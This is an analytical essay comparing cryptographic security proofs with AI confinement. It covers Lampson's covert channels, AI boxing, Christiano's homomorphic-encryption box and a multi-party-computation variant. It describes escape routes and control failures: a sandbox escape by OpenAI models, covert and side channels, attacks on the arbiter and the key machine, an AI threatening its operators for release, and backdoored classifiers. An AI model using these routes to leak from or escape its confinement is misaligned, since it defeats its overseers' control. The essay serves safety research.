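# Can AI confinement be argued like cryptographic security?

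## How cryptographers argue for security, and what confinement asks

AI confinement, also called containment or boxing, is the practice of running an AI system so that it can affect or inform anything outside only through the outputs its operators permit. Computer scientists have studied how to confine untrusted programs since the early 1970s, and since about 2011 a small literature has applied their work to AI systems that may be more capable than the people guarding them. Cryptographers, who design ciphers and other systems to withstand deliberate attack, face a similar kind of opponent and have a settled way of arguing that a design is secure. Could the same kind of argument show that an AI is confined?

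The comparison is appealing because confinement usually rests on weaker evidence than cryptography does. An engineer who runs a suspect program in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to cut it off from the rest of the machine and the network, relies mostly on the fact that known attacks fail. In 2026 OpenAI models broke out of such a sandbox during an internal security test and reached the internet without being told to, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. The evidence for ciphers was once similarly weak. Katz and Lindell write in their standard textbook, *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, that designers used to judge a cipher by how complex or clever it looked, and that attackers eventually broke all the ciphers made that way. Modern cryptographers replaced this habit with a form of argument that has four parts.

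### The four parts of a security argument

Katz and Lindell give the general form of a security claim as "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". A security game specifies the break, and an adversary model specifies the power. A hardness assumption and a reduction are the reason to believe the claim.

A security game is a precisely defined contest between a system and an attacker, and its winning condition defines what counts as a break. Writing one is harder than it looks. Katz and Lindell have often asked students what it means for encryption to be secure, and students tend to start by requiring that no attacker can find the key. But a scheme that ignores its key and outputs the message unencrypted would meet that requirement. Students then require that no attacker can recover the message, which still allows a scheme to reveal 90% of it. In an employment contract,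 which is mostly standard text, that 90% might well include the salary. They next require that no attacker can work out any single character, but a scheme could still leak whether the salary is above or below $100,000. Requiring that an attacker learn nothing "meaningful" leaves that word undefined. Cryptographers instead require that no attacker can compute any function of the message from the ciphertext, the encrypted text.

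They usually turn that answer into a guessing game. The attacker picks two messages of equal length. The defender tosses a coin to choose one, encrypts it and hands over the ciphertext, and the attacker guesses which message was encrypted. Blind guessing wins half the time, and the attacker's advantage is the amount by which it beats that rate, so a success rate of 1/2 + e means an advantage of e. The game also covers the salary example, because an attacker who could tell from a ciphertext whether the salary was above or below $100,000 could submit one contract of each kind and win.

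The adversary model specifies what the attacker can see and do, and how much computing power it has. One attacker might only overhear ciphertexts, while another can also obtain encryptions of messages it chooses. One might have a laptop and another decades of supercomputer time. The model doesn't restrict the attacker's strategy, a rule that Katz and Lindell call the arbitrary adversary principle. Goldreich (2005) explains in *Foundations of Cryptography* that the attacker acts after the designer has finished and will try approaches the designer did not have in mind, so the only justifiable assumptions about the attacker concern its computational abilities. This is the method's most attractive feature for AI, because nobody has to predict what a cleverer opponent would think of if its access and computing power can be limited.

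A limit on computing power helps only if some tasks need more than the limit, and cryptographers have to assume that such tasks exist. Most of their systems require one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, but nobody has proved that these exist. Goldreich points out that a proof would also settle a famous open question by showing that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. The only justification for assuming that one-way functions exist is the shared belief of hundreds or thousands of researchers.

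Cryptographers do not simply assume that a cipher is secure, even though that would save effort. Katz and Lindell explain that nobody has had time to try to refute an assumption invented for one scheme, whereas people can spend years trying to refute a simple one that many schemes share. Goldreich adds that a definition of security might be impossible to meet. The way to find out is to build something that meets it from an assumption people already understand.

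The reduction is a proof that anyone with a successful attack on the system could use it to solve the problem assumed to be hard. The proof relies only on the attack's inputs and outputs, not on how it works inside, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### A worked example: the stream cipher

Suppose two people share a short secret key k, say 128 random bits. A public procedure G, called a pseudorandom generator, stretches k into a string as long as the message m. The sender combines this string with the message using XOR, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they agree, and sends the ciphertext c = m XOR G(k). If the message is 1011 and the stretched key is 0110, the ciphertext is 1101. The receiver computes the same 0110 from k and XORs it with the ciphertext to recover 1011.

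The hardness assumption, which concerns only G, is that no feasible test can tell G(k), for a random key k, from a truly random string of the same length. A test's advantage is how often it answers "generator" on strings from G minus how often it gives that answer on random strings. A test that ignores its input has zero advantage. The assumption is limited to feasible tests because, with unlimited time, a test can always gain a large advantage by searching for a key that produces the string. Checking a proposed key is quick, so the search is in NP, and the lecture notes *PRGs and security* (2023) conclude that a secure generator can exist only if P differs from NP.

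Now suppose that some eavesdropper, traditionally called Eve, wins the guessing game against this cipher with probability 1/2 + e. Nobody needs to know how she does it. Anyone could use her to build a test for G:

1. Take the string r under test, which is either G(k) or truly random.
2. Let Eve choose her two messages, m0 and m1.
3. Toss a coin to select one of them, and give Eve that message XOR r.
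4. If Eve guesses the coin correctly, answer "generator". Otherwise answer "random".

When r comes from G, Eve is playing the real game, so she guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + e, and the test outputs "generator" with the same probability. When r is truly random, each bit of the message flips with probability 1/2, so the result is a random string whichever message the coin selected. Eve therefore learns nothing about the coin and is right exactly half the time, however clever she is. The test's advantage is the difference, (1/2 + e) − 1/2 = e. The test runs Eve once, tosses a coin and computes an XOR.

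Suppose, for example, that cryptographers assume no test running for 2^80 steps has an advantage above 2^-40 against G. Then no eavesdropper with the same budget, minus the small overhead, can beat a coin toss by more than 2^-40, or about one part in a trillion. An eavesdropper with an advantage of 2^-30 would yield a test with the same advantage, roughly a thousand times the assumed limit, and the assumption would be false. With a 128-bit key, the assumption at least holds against brute-force search, because trying 2^80 keys covers only a fraction 2^-48 of all keys.

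The guarantee is narrow. It covers only attackers limited to 2^80 steps, or about 1.2 × 10^24, which a machine performing 10^18 steps a second would complete in two weeks. The guarantee would no longer hold if someone found a fast test for G, because the reduction, though still a correct proof, would start from a false premise.

### The one-time pad, which needs no assumption

If the two people replace G(k) with truly random bits, as many as the message has, and never reuse them, the cipher becomes the one-time pad. The half of the argument above that assumes truly random bits is then the entire proof. For any ciphertext and any message of the same length, exactly one pad encrypts that message to that ciphertext. All pads are equally likely, so the ciphertext gives Eve no evidence for one message over another. Her advantage is zero even with unlimited computing power, which cryptographers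 call information-theoretic security. A proof that P equals NP would therefore not affect the pad's security, though it would show that the stream cipher is insecure.

Barak explains in the lecture notes *CS 127* that this kind of secrecy requires one bit of key, exchanged in advance, for every bit of message, and that a short program can break any scheme that uses a 128-bit key on a 129-bit message. A given ciphertext can decrypt to at most 2^128 messages, one for each key, but there are 2^129 possible messages, so an attacker with unlimited time can rule out at least half of them. People who want short keys must therefore go back to assuming that the attacker has limited time.

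### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gives the classic statement of confinement. It describes a customer who wants to run a service program on confidential data, for instance to work out a tax return, but does not trust the program's owner. The confinement problem is to prevent the program from leaking the data to its owner. The customer will generally see no sign of such a leak, whereas a program that does its job badly at least leaves a wrong answer as evidence.

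Some leaks are crude, as when the service remembers the customer's data until the service's owner next calls it, writes the data to a file the owner can read, or sends the owner a message. The bill is harder to deal with because the owner has to receive a copy. If the service sets the amount, it can choose one that encodes something about the customer. A bill between $10.00 and $19.99 has a thousand possible values, so it can carry almost ten bits, more than enough to encode an income bracket. Lampson thought that restricting the form of the bill could cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures.

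Information can also leak through routes that nobody built for communication. Many systems refuse to open a file for writing while another program is reading it, so a service can signal by opening and closing files while another program keeps trying to write to them. Lampson gives a complete procedure that uses three files, one for the data and two to keep sender and receiver in step. A service can also vary its load on the machine while a program belonging to the owner watches the machine slow down and speed up. Lampson named channels of this last kind covert channels, and the term now covers any way for a confined program to signal deliberately through something not meant for communication.

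Lampson observes that a covert channel with any nonzero effect on the system, however small, can carry information reliably with a suitable code. Claude Shannon's theory of communication can be used to calculate the rate. If the receiver reads each signal correctly 51 times in 100, the channel carries about 0.0003 bits per signal, so sending one bit reliably takes around 3,500 signals. At a thousand signals a second, that is a bit every few seconds. If the receiver's advantage over guessing were only 2^-40, the figure from the cipher example, each bit would take around 2^80 signals. Cryptographers can ignore advantages that small, but programs sharing a computer usually disturb each other far more than that.

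Lampson proposes a set of rules for confinement. Total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, would be sufficient but is quite impractical. The workable version lets a confined program call others if they are either confined too or trusted. The supervisor, the part of the operating system that runs everything else, has to be trusted. It is therefore part of what security engineers now call the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Lampson proposes masking for the bill and the covert channels, which means that the customer, not the service, determines what goes into them. The customer computes the bill from published rules, and the service may accept or refuse it. Any refusal should come before the service reads the data, since a refusal that depended on the data would itself leak a bit of information.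 The supervisor enforces the customer's choices on the covert channels by slowing the program down or adding spurious disk activity. If this takes too many resources, the customer can settle for a limit on the channel's capacity.

Lampson's note fits the cryptographic template more closely than its age suggests. It asks that "any program, if confined, will be unable to leak data", which places no more limits on the program's strategy than cryptography places on Eve's. Like the one-time pad, Lampson's rules do not rely on any problem being hard. The pad works because the ciphertext does not depend on the message, and masking works because the bill does not depend on anything the service chooses.

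Lampson's note lacks a closed list of channels. The rules of the cryptographic game give Eve a single string and nothing else. A program on a real machine interacts with many things, and the supervisor has to find and block every channel among them. Lampson doubted that there is a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and called the case for his confinement rules a plausibility argument that takes the examples as a sufficient list. Writing about cryptographic definitions three decades later, Goldreich warns against this procedure. He calls trying to list all undesired situations "infeasible and prone to error" and says the designer should instead describe an ideal system and prove that the real one behaves like it. Nobody can do that for a whole computer without first specifying which of its physical effects the description includes.

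### From untrusted programs to AI

*Leakproofing the singularity* (Yampolskiy, 2011) extended the problem to AI, in response to the philosopher David Chalmers's discussion of whether people could keep a superintelligent AI in a leakproof environment. Yampolskiy defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for talking to such a system. The proposals included a way of communicating that resists steganography (messages hidden inside innocent-looking ones), a scale of communication levels graded by how much information passes, and a notion of safe questions. Yampolskiy claimed in the abstract only that the protocol might delay harm, and in a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, called long-term secure confinement unlikely. The essay's example of a covert channel is an AI that sends Morse code by controlling its processor's cooling fan.

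Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy gave a more practical motive in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016). Careful developers of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most mental tasks, would want to test it thoroughly before use, but testing a system that capable may itself be unsafe. Their *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) presents containment as a tool for the testing period, not a lasting solution. The three had searched a public database of software flaws and found that every major sandboxing product they checked had had critical vulnerabilities within the previous two years. They thought disconnecting the machine from the internet would not be enough, because the AI could still falsify its tests, interfere with the monitoring or alter the hardware.

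Babcock and colleagues want a design that people will eventually become confident in after enough independent review, and they would combine several different kinds of mechanisms so that a flaw in one does not compromise the whole. This is sensible engineering, but the stream cipher is supported by a different kind of argument. They ask for something like that argument only for what they call heavy containment, where they propose provably secure communication protocols and define security as preventing the AI from sending messages complex enough to manipulate people. This is the beginning of a security game, but someone would still have to specify how complex a message can safely be.

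Lampson's setting also changes when the confined program is an AI. Lampson's customer wants to keep particular data from the service's owner. The developers of a dangerous AI want to protect everything outside, and they can't define a leak by listing secrets, because the AI may do harm with something it worked out for itself. The receiver may not be an owner waiting for a signal. It could be another computer, or the gatekeeper, the person who reads the AI's output and could release the AI or act for it. Masking is the hardest part to apply to AI. The customer could fix the bill in advance because the bill wasn't the reason for using the service. But developers run an AI for its answers, and if they determined every answer themselves, they would learn nothing from it.

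Cryptographers have begun to write security games for AI, but these have gaps too. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, represent helpfulness and harmlessness by a yes-or-no condition on the system's output, but concede that for general-purpose systems no algorithm can define what is correct or useful. They define security as protection against malicious actors other than the model, and their adversary is an outsider who tampers with training data or prompts, whereas confinement has to treat the model itself as the adversary. Vaikuntanathan's lecture slides, *Cryptography and AI*, list several attacks on filters for AI models' inputs and outputs, and note that the field still has no definition of alignment, the property those filters are meant to secure. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement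 Problem*, argues that even a strict limit on leaked bits need not limit the harm, so such a limit might not be the right condition either.

The most literal way to combine the two fields is to run the AI under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets someone run any program on encrypted data without learning the data or the result. Whatever the method, anyone arguing for confinement the way cryptographers argue for security would have to fill in the right-hand column below.

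| Part of the argument | In the stream cipher | What confinement would need |
|---|---|---|
| Security game | Eve wins by guessing which of two messages the ciphertext hides | A winning condition that covers every harmful escape, whether through permitted outputs, covert channels or physical effects |
| Adversary model | Eve sees one ciphertext and runs for at most 2^80 steps | Limits on what the AI can observe, compute and influence, with its strategy left open |
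| Hardness assumption | No test within that budget tells G(k) from random bits with advantage above 2^-40 | A precisely stated problem that the AI cannot solve, or, as with the one-time pad, a design that needs none |
| Reduction | Any successful Eve becomes a test for G | A proof that any escape, by any route, would solve that problem |

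## Running an AI under encryption: the strongest case for the analogy

The proposal that comes closest to filling that right-hand column is *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010). Paul Christiano, then a cryptographer and later an AI alignment researcher, suggested running a dangerous AI under fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), so that the computer running it would handle only ciphertext. He argued by reduction that if the AI's run had any outside effect that a feasible test could detect, someone could use that effect to break the encryption. The reduction holds up well, but much of the argument since 2010 has been about the parts of the box it does not cover.

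### Computing on data without reading it

A computer normally has to decrypt a file before it can work on it. Homomorphic encryption lets it work on the ciphertext directly, and decrypting the result gives the same answer as working on the plain data. *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough* (Schneier, 2009) gives a simple example in which P is encrypted, the ciphertext is doubled, and decrypting it gives 2P. Cryptographers knew in the 1970s that the RSA cipher preserves multiplication, and by the 1980s they had other ciphers that preserve addition. A secure cipher that preserves both lets a computer run any program on encrypted data, because every computation breaks down into additions and multiplications of bits. Craig Gentry, a researcher at IBM, found the first such cipher.

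A toy cipher shows how this can work. The secret key is an odd number, such as 101. Encryption adds the bit to a random multiple of 101 and a small random even number. Decryption divides by 101 and takes the remainder, which is odd for 1 and even for 0. Two encryptions of 1 could be 714 (7 × 101 + 7) and 510 (5 × 101 + 5). Their sum, 1,224, leaves a remainder of 12 and so decrypts to 0, the XOR of the two bits. Their product, 364,140, leaves 35 and decrypts to 1, which is 1 × 1. The person doing the addition and multiplication doesn't need to know the key or the bits.

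The remainder grows with each multiplication. Multiplying by 510 again would bring it to 175, which is more than 101, so dividing by 101 would leave 74 and the answer would be wrong. Real schemes use far larger numbers and regularly refresh their ciphertexts, in a slow step called bootstrapping, so that the computation can continue.

FHE has the same security game as the stream cipher. In *Rate-1 Quantum Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Chardouvelis, Döttling and Malavolta (2021) write the requirement as Enc(pk, m0) ≈ Enc(pk, m1), meaning that no feasible test can tell encryptions of two messages, m0 and m1, apart. Anyone can encrypt with the public key pk, but decrypting takes a separate secret key. Gentry's proof assumes that a certain problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, is hard. Recent attacks on lattice problems have brought new scrutiny to such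 assumptions.

Some readers of Christiano's post objected that FHE encrypts data, not programs, and pointed to a proof that general-purpose obfuscation is impossible. Obfuscation means scrambling a program so that anyone can run it and read its results but can learn nothing else about it. Christiano replied that a program is data for the interpreter that runs it. The computer runs a public interpreter, and the AI's code is part of the encrypted input. The impossibility proof doesn't apply, because an FHE run produces only encrypted results, whereas an obfuscated program produces readable ones.

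### Christiano's box

Christiano had a particular use in mind. Suppose researchers can build a powerful AI but not a "friendly" one, meaning one whose goals are good for people. Suppose they also have software that can certify at least some friendly AIs as friendly. They could then ask the dangerous AI to design a certifiable one, as follows:

1. The operators generate a public key and a secret key, and keep the secret key on a machine well away from the computer that will run the AI.
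2. They encrypt the AI's code, along with any data about the world that it needs.
3. The working computer runs the interpreter on this ciphertext for a fixed time. The AI's answer comes out as more ciphertext.
4. The operators delete the AI. The working computer then runs a checking program, which Christiano calls the arbiter, on the encrypted answer. The result is one encrypted bit that means pass or fail.
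5. The machine with the secret key decrypts that bit and nothing else.
6. If the bit means fail, the operators do nothing more. If it means pass, they run the new AI under encryption too, and decrypt only the message it produces.

Christiano later added that the method suits any problem with a unique answer that a program can check, so it does not depend on certifying friendliness. The operators could ask for the two prime factors of a 600-digit number, smaller one first. The arbiter would multiply them and compare the result with the original number. Only one answer can pass, so the AI can choose only whether to give it. If several answers would pass, the AI can influence the operators by choosing among them, and the harm it could do that way depends on the question.

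### The reduction

Suppose a detector can tell whether the working computer is running the AI or a harmless program of the same length, such as one that adds up random numbers. The detector could be a thermometer, a radio receiver, or a person who notices that the computer has started copying files to the internet. Anyone could use it to play the guessing game against the encryption. The player submits the AI and the harmless program as the two messages, receives an encryption of one, runs the working computer on it, and gives the detector's result as the answer. This takes only the public key, so the rules allow it.

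If the detector signalled "AI" in 60% of runs with the AI and in 10% of runs with the harmless program, the player would guess correctly (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75% of the time. That is an advantage of 25%, so the encryption would be broken. Conversely, if no feasible attacker has an advantage above e, then any outcome that a feasible test can detect has a probability at most 2e higher with the AI inside than with the harmless program. If e is 2^-40, the figure from the stream cipher, the probability that the working computer attacks the network is at most 2^-39 higher when it runs the AI than when it adds up random numbers.

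The reduction limits only effects that a feasible test could detect. That is a small concession, since the harms people want to prevent, such as theft, sabotage or a copy of the AI spreading online, are easy to detect once they happen.

Lampson could not find a rigorous way to list every channel out of an ordinary computer. Christiano's reduction doesn't need a list, because any channel, including one nobody has thought of, would serve as a detector. It also follows Goldreich's advice to describe an ideal system, here a computer running a harmless program, and prove that the real one behaves like it.

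### Who would have to break the encryption

The encrypted program has nothing to break, because it sees its own memory and inputs as ordinary readable data and never sees the ciphertext that represents them on the physical machine. This addresses several commenters' doubt that a code designed by humans could hold a superintelligence, which might be good at breaking codes. The program can decide to store a 1 instead of a 0, but either choice reaches the outside as a long string that looks random. The choice makes a difference only if something outside the box, which cryptographers call a distinguisher, can tell the two kinds of string apart.

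One commenter suggested that an AI that knew the public key could get around this by encrypting many messages until it found one whose ciphertext formed a recognisable pattern. Christiano answered that the encryption is randomised. The same message has a vast number of possible ciphertexts, and the AI can't predict which one the working computer will hold because it doesn't know the random numbers the operators used. The guessing game already allows for an AI that knows the public key, since the attacker sees that key before choosing the two messages.

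Whether the AI can learn its own ciphertext depends on how the operators run the box. If they recorded the working computer's memory and fed the recording back in as new input, an AI that could solve the lattice problem might work out the key and then choose messages whose ciphertexts had visible patterns. The original design avoids this because the operators encrypt everything the AI will need before the run begins.

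Encryption also protects against leaks through the working computer's heat and radiation. These are side channels, physical effects of a computation that reveal information and that the mathematical model leaves out. They are usually how a cipher with sound mathematics is broken. The working computer has no secret key to leak, which is the usual danger. Its heat, timing and radio noise depend only on the ciphertext, the public key and its surroundings, so they can't reveal anything that the ciphertext doesn't. Yampolskiy's AI that sends Morse code with the cooling fan would fail here, because the processor carries out the same sequence of operations whichever program is encrypted.

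A commenter raised the same point years later, citing Meltdown and Spectre, two processor flaws that let one program read another's data. The commenter suggested that the AI might be able to signal by pausing. Christiano replied that a homomorphic computation cannot pause, because the machine running it cannot detect when the program calls for a pause. The security model already treats that machine as an adversary, so security does not depend on the machine being free of flaws.

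This still assumes that the room, the wiring and the air can't solve lattice problems, and that no person or computer receiving their signals can either. Christiano lists ways this could be false. Physics might work differently from what physicists expect, a quantum computer might solve the problem quickly, or the best attack might be faster than anyone thought. But he also writes, "There is no opportunity for an AI to outthink me if I am right." Each of these failures would come from an error about mathematics or physics that the designers made in advance, and the confined AI can't make such errors more likely by being clever.

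Codebreaking outside the box is a more realistic worry. A second AI that could solve lattice problems and had access to the working computer's memory could read the first AI's messages, or recover its code and run it unencrypted. The hardness assumption must therefore hold against every outside codebreaker with access to the ciphertext.

### The key, the arbiter and the opened answer

The proof does not cover the machine that holds the secret key. Christiano acknowledges that this machine's radiation can leak information about the key. A sufficiently capable AI might reconstruct the key if its data about the world included detailed enough sensor readings. He suggested running the computations that use the key on a quantum computer, which could probably guarantee that nothing leaked. The more ambitious suggestion was to destroy the key and keep a restricted version that could decrypt an answer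 only if it had passed the check.

The restricted key would also guard against someone decrypting a failed answer just to look at it, a problem that a commenter raised and Christiano acknowledged. When Christiano wrote, nobody knew how to make such a key, and it was probably impossible on ordinary computers. Christiano later commented that cryptographers had since found credible ways to build a weaker kind of obfuscation that the impossibility proof doesn't rule out. This obfuscation would be the more natural tool for the job, though even slower than FHE.

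The key machine can also be attacked through the ciphertexts it receives. *FHE as a Puzzle Piece*, published by the FHE software company Zama, describes how a malicious party can extract the secret key by repeatedly sending specially built garbage to someone who decrypts it and reacts. In Christiano's box, the reaction would be the published pass or fail. Flaws in the working computer can therefore be ignored only until someone decrypts what it returns. Using a fresh key for every run would prevent the repetition this attack needs.

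Commenters attacked the arbiter more than any other part, asking why it would be immune to a superintelligence that can send it anything. Christiano replied that the AI's only contact with the arbiter is one string of bits of an agreed length. The arbiter is simple enough for people to prove how it will behave on every such string, and it runs only after they have deleted the AI. Designers should not use an arbiter more complicated than they can verify. The arbiter also runs under encryption, so even a successful attack on it could only turn a fail into a pass.

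Another commenter suggested using several arbiters. If two arbiters each had an independent 50% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the AI would have only a 25% chance of being able to fool both. Someone else replied that nobody could know that the flaws were independent, an objection that applies to layered defences in general, including the combination of mechanisms that Babcock and colleagues recommend. Even if the flaws were independent, 25% is far higher than 2^-40.

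Once the arbiter passes an answer and the operators decrypt it, the reduction no longer applies. It depends on two runs being indistinguishable without the key, and the operators have now used the key. The decrypted answer affects them as an ordinary message would.

One objection in the thread is that the AI could threaten its operator without sending a message, because the operator can predict the threat. An operator who has read the AI's code, or simply knows what such systems are like, might expect it to create humanlike minds inside the box and threaten to harm them unless it is released. The guessing game doesn't cover this case, because it concerns observers who don't know which program is running, and the operator does know. Christiano answered that the danger exists as soon as anyone has the code, and that running it under encryption is no worse than leaving it on a disk. That seems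 right about information, though a person may well feel a threat more strongly once the program is running.

### Certifying an AI built by a hostile one

In the comment thread, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligent AI, objected to the plan for using the quarantine rather than to the quarantine itself. He thought it very unlikely that people would be able to build a hostile superintelligence and prove that a mind it had made was friendly, yet be unable to build a friendly AI directly. The proof techniques he hoped for would start with a fairly simple program written by trusted people and show that each change it made to itself preserved their intentions. Checking a finished AI from a hostile source would take much stronger techniques.

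Christiano thought it very unlikely that people would learn to build a friendly AI before they could build a hostile one, so they might need a plan of this kind. He also thought Yudkowsky was underestimating how much a superintelligence could help. If the operators had a formal language for defining friendliness, they could demand that the superintelligence supply a proof in that language along with the new AI, and a computer could check the proof. Christiano admitted that defining friendliness formally might be as hard as the original problem.

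Another commenter used Yudkowsky's own approach to defend the plan. If researchers ever had a theory of which changes to a program preserve its friendliness, the hostile AI could take a program already known to be friendly and submit a modified version with a list of the changes. The arbiter would check each change. It could reject many good programs without much harm, but it must never accept a bad one, since the AI would be searching for bad programs that pass the check.

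Later cryptographic work supports Yudkowsky on one point. A talk summary on the OpenAI Forum describes how a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor in a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier behaves normally, but anyone with the backdoor's key can change its answer on any input by altering the input slightly. Without the key, no observer with limited computing power can detect the backdoor. An arbiter that only examined or tested a new AI could therefore miss such a backdoor, in which case cryptography would be helping the confined AI. An arbiter that demanded a proof of good behaviour on every input would avoid the problem, because no sound proof exists for a program that has the backdoor. But such a proof requires a definition of good behaviour, which Christiano conceded might be too hard to provide.

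Christiano wrote at the time that "The weak point of the scheme is the friendliness test, not the quarantine", and the thread supports this. The box looks much more useful for factoring numbers or proving theorems than for delivering a new AI. In a later comment, Christiano still considered the cryptography sound but no longer endorsed the proposal or found it interesting.

### Splitting the AI between computers

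In July 2026, a commenter in the same thread announced a version of the box that needs no hardness assumption. It uses secure multi-party computation (MPC), in which several parties compute a result together while none of them learns the inputs. The operators would split the AI's code and data into pieces called shares and give them to three computers. Two groups of cryptographers independently discovered the underlying method in the 1980s.

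Suppose one number in the AI's memory is 3, and all arithmetic is modulo 7, so numbers wrap round to 0 after 6. The operators pick a random slope, say 2, which gives the line f(x) = 3 + 2x. The first computer receives the share f(1) = 5. The second receives f(2) = 7, which wraps round to 0, and the third receives f(3) = 9, which wraps round to 2.

The first computer's 5 reveals nothing about the secret. If the secret were 0, the slope would have to be 5, and if it were 1, the slope would have to be 4. Each of the seven possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and all slopes are equally likely, just as every message fits exactly one pad in the one-time pad. Two computers together can easily recover the secret. From the first computer's value to the second's, the line goes from 5 to 0 in one step, so its slope is −5, which is 2 modulo 7. Going back one step from f(1) gives the secret, 5 − 2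 = 3.

The computers can also calculate with numbers they can't read. Say a second secret, 4, lies on the line 4 + x and has the shares 5, 6 and 0. To add the secrets, each computer adds its two shares. The results, 3, 6 and 2, lie on the line 0 + 3x, whose constant term, 0, is 3 + 4 modulo 7. To multiply the secrets, each computer multiplies its two shares. The results, 4, 0 and 0, lie on the curve 5 + 4x + 2x², whose constant term, 5, is 3 × 4 modulo 7.

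This curve is a parabola, which takes three points to determine instead of two, and another multiplication would produce a curve that three computers could not determine. So after each multiplication, the computers turn the parabola back into a line. They jointly generate a random number that none of them knows, add it to the product in shared form, and reveal the total. Each then subtracts its share of the random number from the total. If the random number were 6, they would reveal 5 + 6 = 11, which is 4 modulo 7. Since the random number was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 6, no one can learn anything about the 5 from the 4.

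Each computer handles only numbers that have the same distribution whatever program the operators have split among the computers. A detector attached to one computer therefore has an advantage of exactly zero, so the scheme has information-theoretic security, like the one-time pad.

The author had tried another design first. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, a post from December 2023, proposed a form of FHE for quantum computers that was supposed to need no hardness assumption either. Some months later, *Disproving and partially fixing a fully homomorphic encryption scheme with perfect secrecy* reported a flaw in that scheme and a fix that worked for only some quantum operations. A scheme that needs no hardness assumption still needs a correct proof, but an undiscovered flaw is less likely in the MPC protocols because they have had about four decades of scrutiny.

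Instead of the hardness assumption, this argument assumes that no two parties pool their shares, that all of them follow the protocol, and that the links between them are private. Those links would have to be guarded cables or use one-time pads, because ordinary public-key encryption would bring back a hardness assumption.

Among people, the premise means that two administrators must not conspire, but among machines confining an AI it also has to cover physical traces. Suppose each computer gives off a faint radio pulse whenever it handles a share equal to 0. Each computer individually pulses one time in seven, whatever the secret is. But the first two computers can pulse together only if the secret is 0, because a line that is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 2 is 0 everywhere. When the secret is 0, they pulse together whenever the slope is 0, which is also one time in seven. A receiver that picks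 up both computers can therefore tell a 0 from any other number by waiting for a double pulse. The AI decides which numbers it stores, so it could send a message this way.

Receiving that message doesn't require breaking a code. Two computers on the same power supply might be enough, if two pulses at once caused a voltage dip that a single pulse did not. Someone comparing recordings from two of the MPC computers might need only subtraction, whereas learning anything from Christiano's working computer would require solving a lattice problem, even with a recording of its every emission. The safety argument in the July proposal is that the AI cannot affect any of the computers, taken one at a time. That argument is valid for each computer separately, but it doesn't cover an effect that depends on two of them together.

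The proposal cites covert channels that researchers have confirmed at distances of up to 87.5 metres, and recommends putting the computers at least a kilometre apart, possibly underground, each inside a metal cage that blocks radio waves and with no connections except the cables between them. More computers would also help. With five of them and suitable curves, any two could leak to each other without revealing anything, and it would take three to recover a secret. But these are ordinary engineering precautions, and nobody can show that they reduce the leak to zero or to 2^-40. The MPC box has the stronger mathematics of the two, but its security depends more on physical isolation.

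### What each version costs

Running a program under FHE takes far more computation than running it normally. In the 2010 thread, Christiano guessed that a program might run "only a couple billion times slower" with the methods and dedicated hardware of the time, and hoped that researchers could eventually reduce the slowdown to about 100 times. A later forum analysis, which concluded that FHE boxing was impractical, put the overhead at 1,000 to 1,000,000 times.

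Recent measurements on language models fall within that range. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes running an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) through Llama 3 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters. The run took 366.4 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a prompt of the same length on one H100, and 25.3 seconds on eight.

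Without encryption, the H100 has to read all the model's parameters from memory at least once. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 16 gigabytes, and the chip reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so this takes about 5 milliseconds. By this rough estimate, the 94.5 seconds that You and colleagues measured is around 20,000 times as long as an unencrypted run, and Fan and colleagues' 366.4 seconds is around 75,000 times as long. The true ratios are probably somewhat lower, because 5 milliseconds is the least an unencrypted run could take.

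The overhead is also falling quickly. You et al. ran BERT-Base, a much smaller language model, in 24.6 seconds on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, compared with 602 seconds for an earlier system. This weakens the claim that FHE boxing will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, though an overhead of thousands of times would still rule it out for most purposes.

Christiano's box would need more computation than these experiments. The experiments hide a user's prompt from the company that runs the model, and Fan and colleagues treat the model's parameters as public and leave them unencrypted. The box is meant to confine the model itself, so the parameters would have to be encrypted as well. Most of the arithmetic would then involve multiplying two encrypted numbers, which is slower than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. The timing from You and colleagues also covers only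 the processing of the prompt, and writing an answer takes a further pass through the model for each new token.

The main performance figure for MPC comes from the July 2026 proposal, which tested the protocol on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules and can in principle carry out any computation. A large pattern took about one second per step, roughly three times as long as without the protocol. But the demonstration kept all three parties' shares in one program on one computer, so it left out the delay of sending messages between sites and did not meet the premise that the shares stay apart.

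The delay matters because the computers have to exchange messages whenever they multiply, though they can handle many multiplications at once if none depends on another's result. At the speed of light, a message takes about 3.3 microseconds to travel one kilometre. A computation with a million multiplications in sequence would therefore spend at least 3.3 seconds waiting if the computers were a kilometre apart, and almost 12 hours if they were on opposite sides of the Earth. Fan and colleagues count the volume of data, along with the repeated exchanges, as the main overhead of running MPC systems.

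For a language model, the slowdown is therefore likely to be well above threefold. *FESC* (2026), a paper on private computation with AI models, cites a paper on an MPC system called PUMA, whose title gives a time of five minutes for LLaMA-7B. That model is about as large as the one in the FHE tests, and the time falls between the two FHE times on a single H100, though PUMA is older and the hardware may differ.

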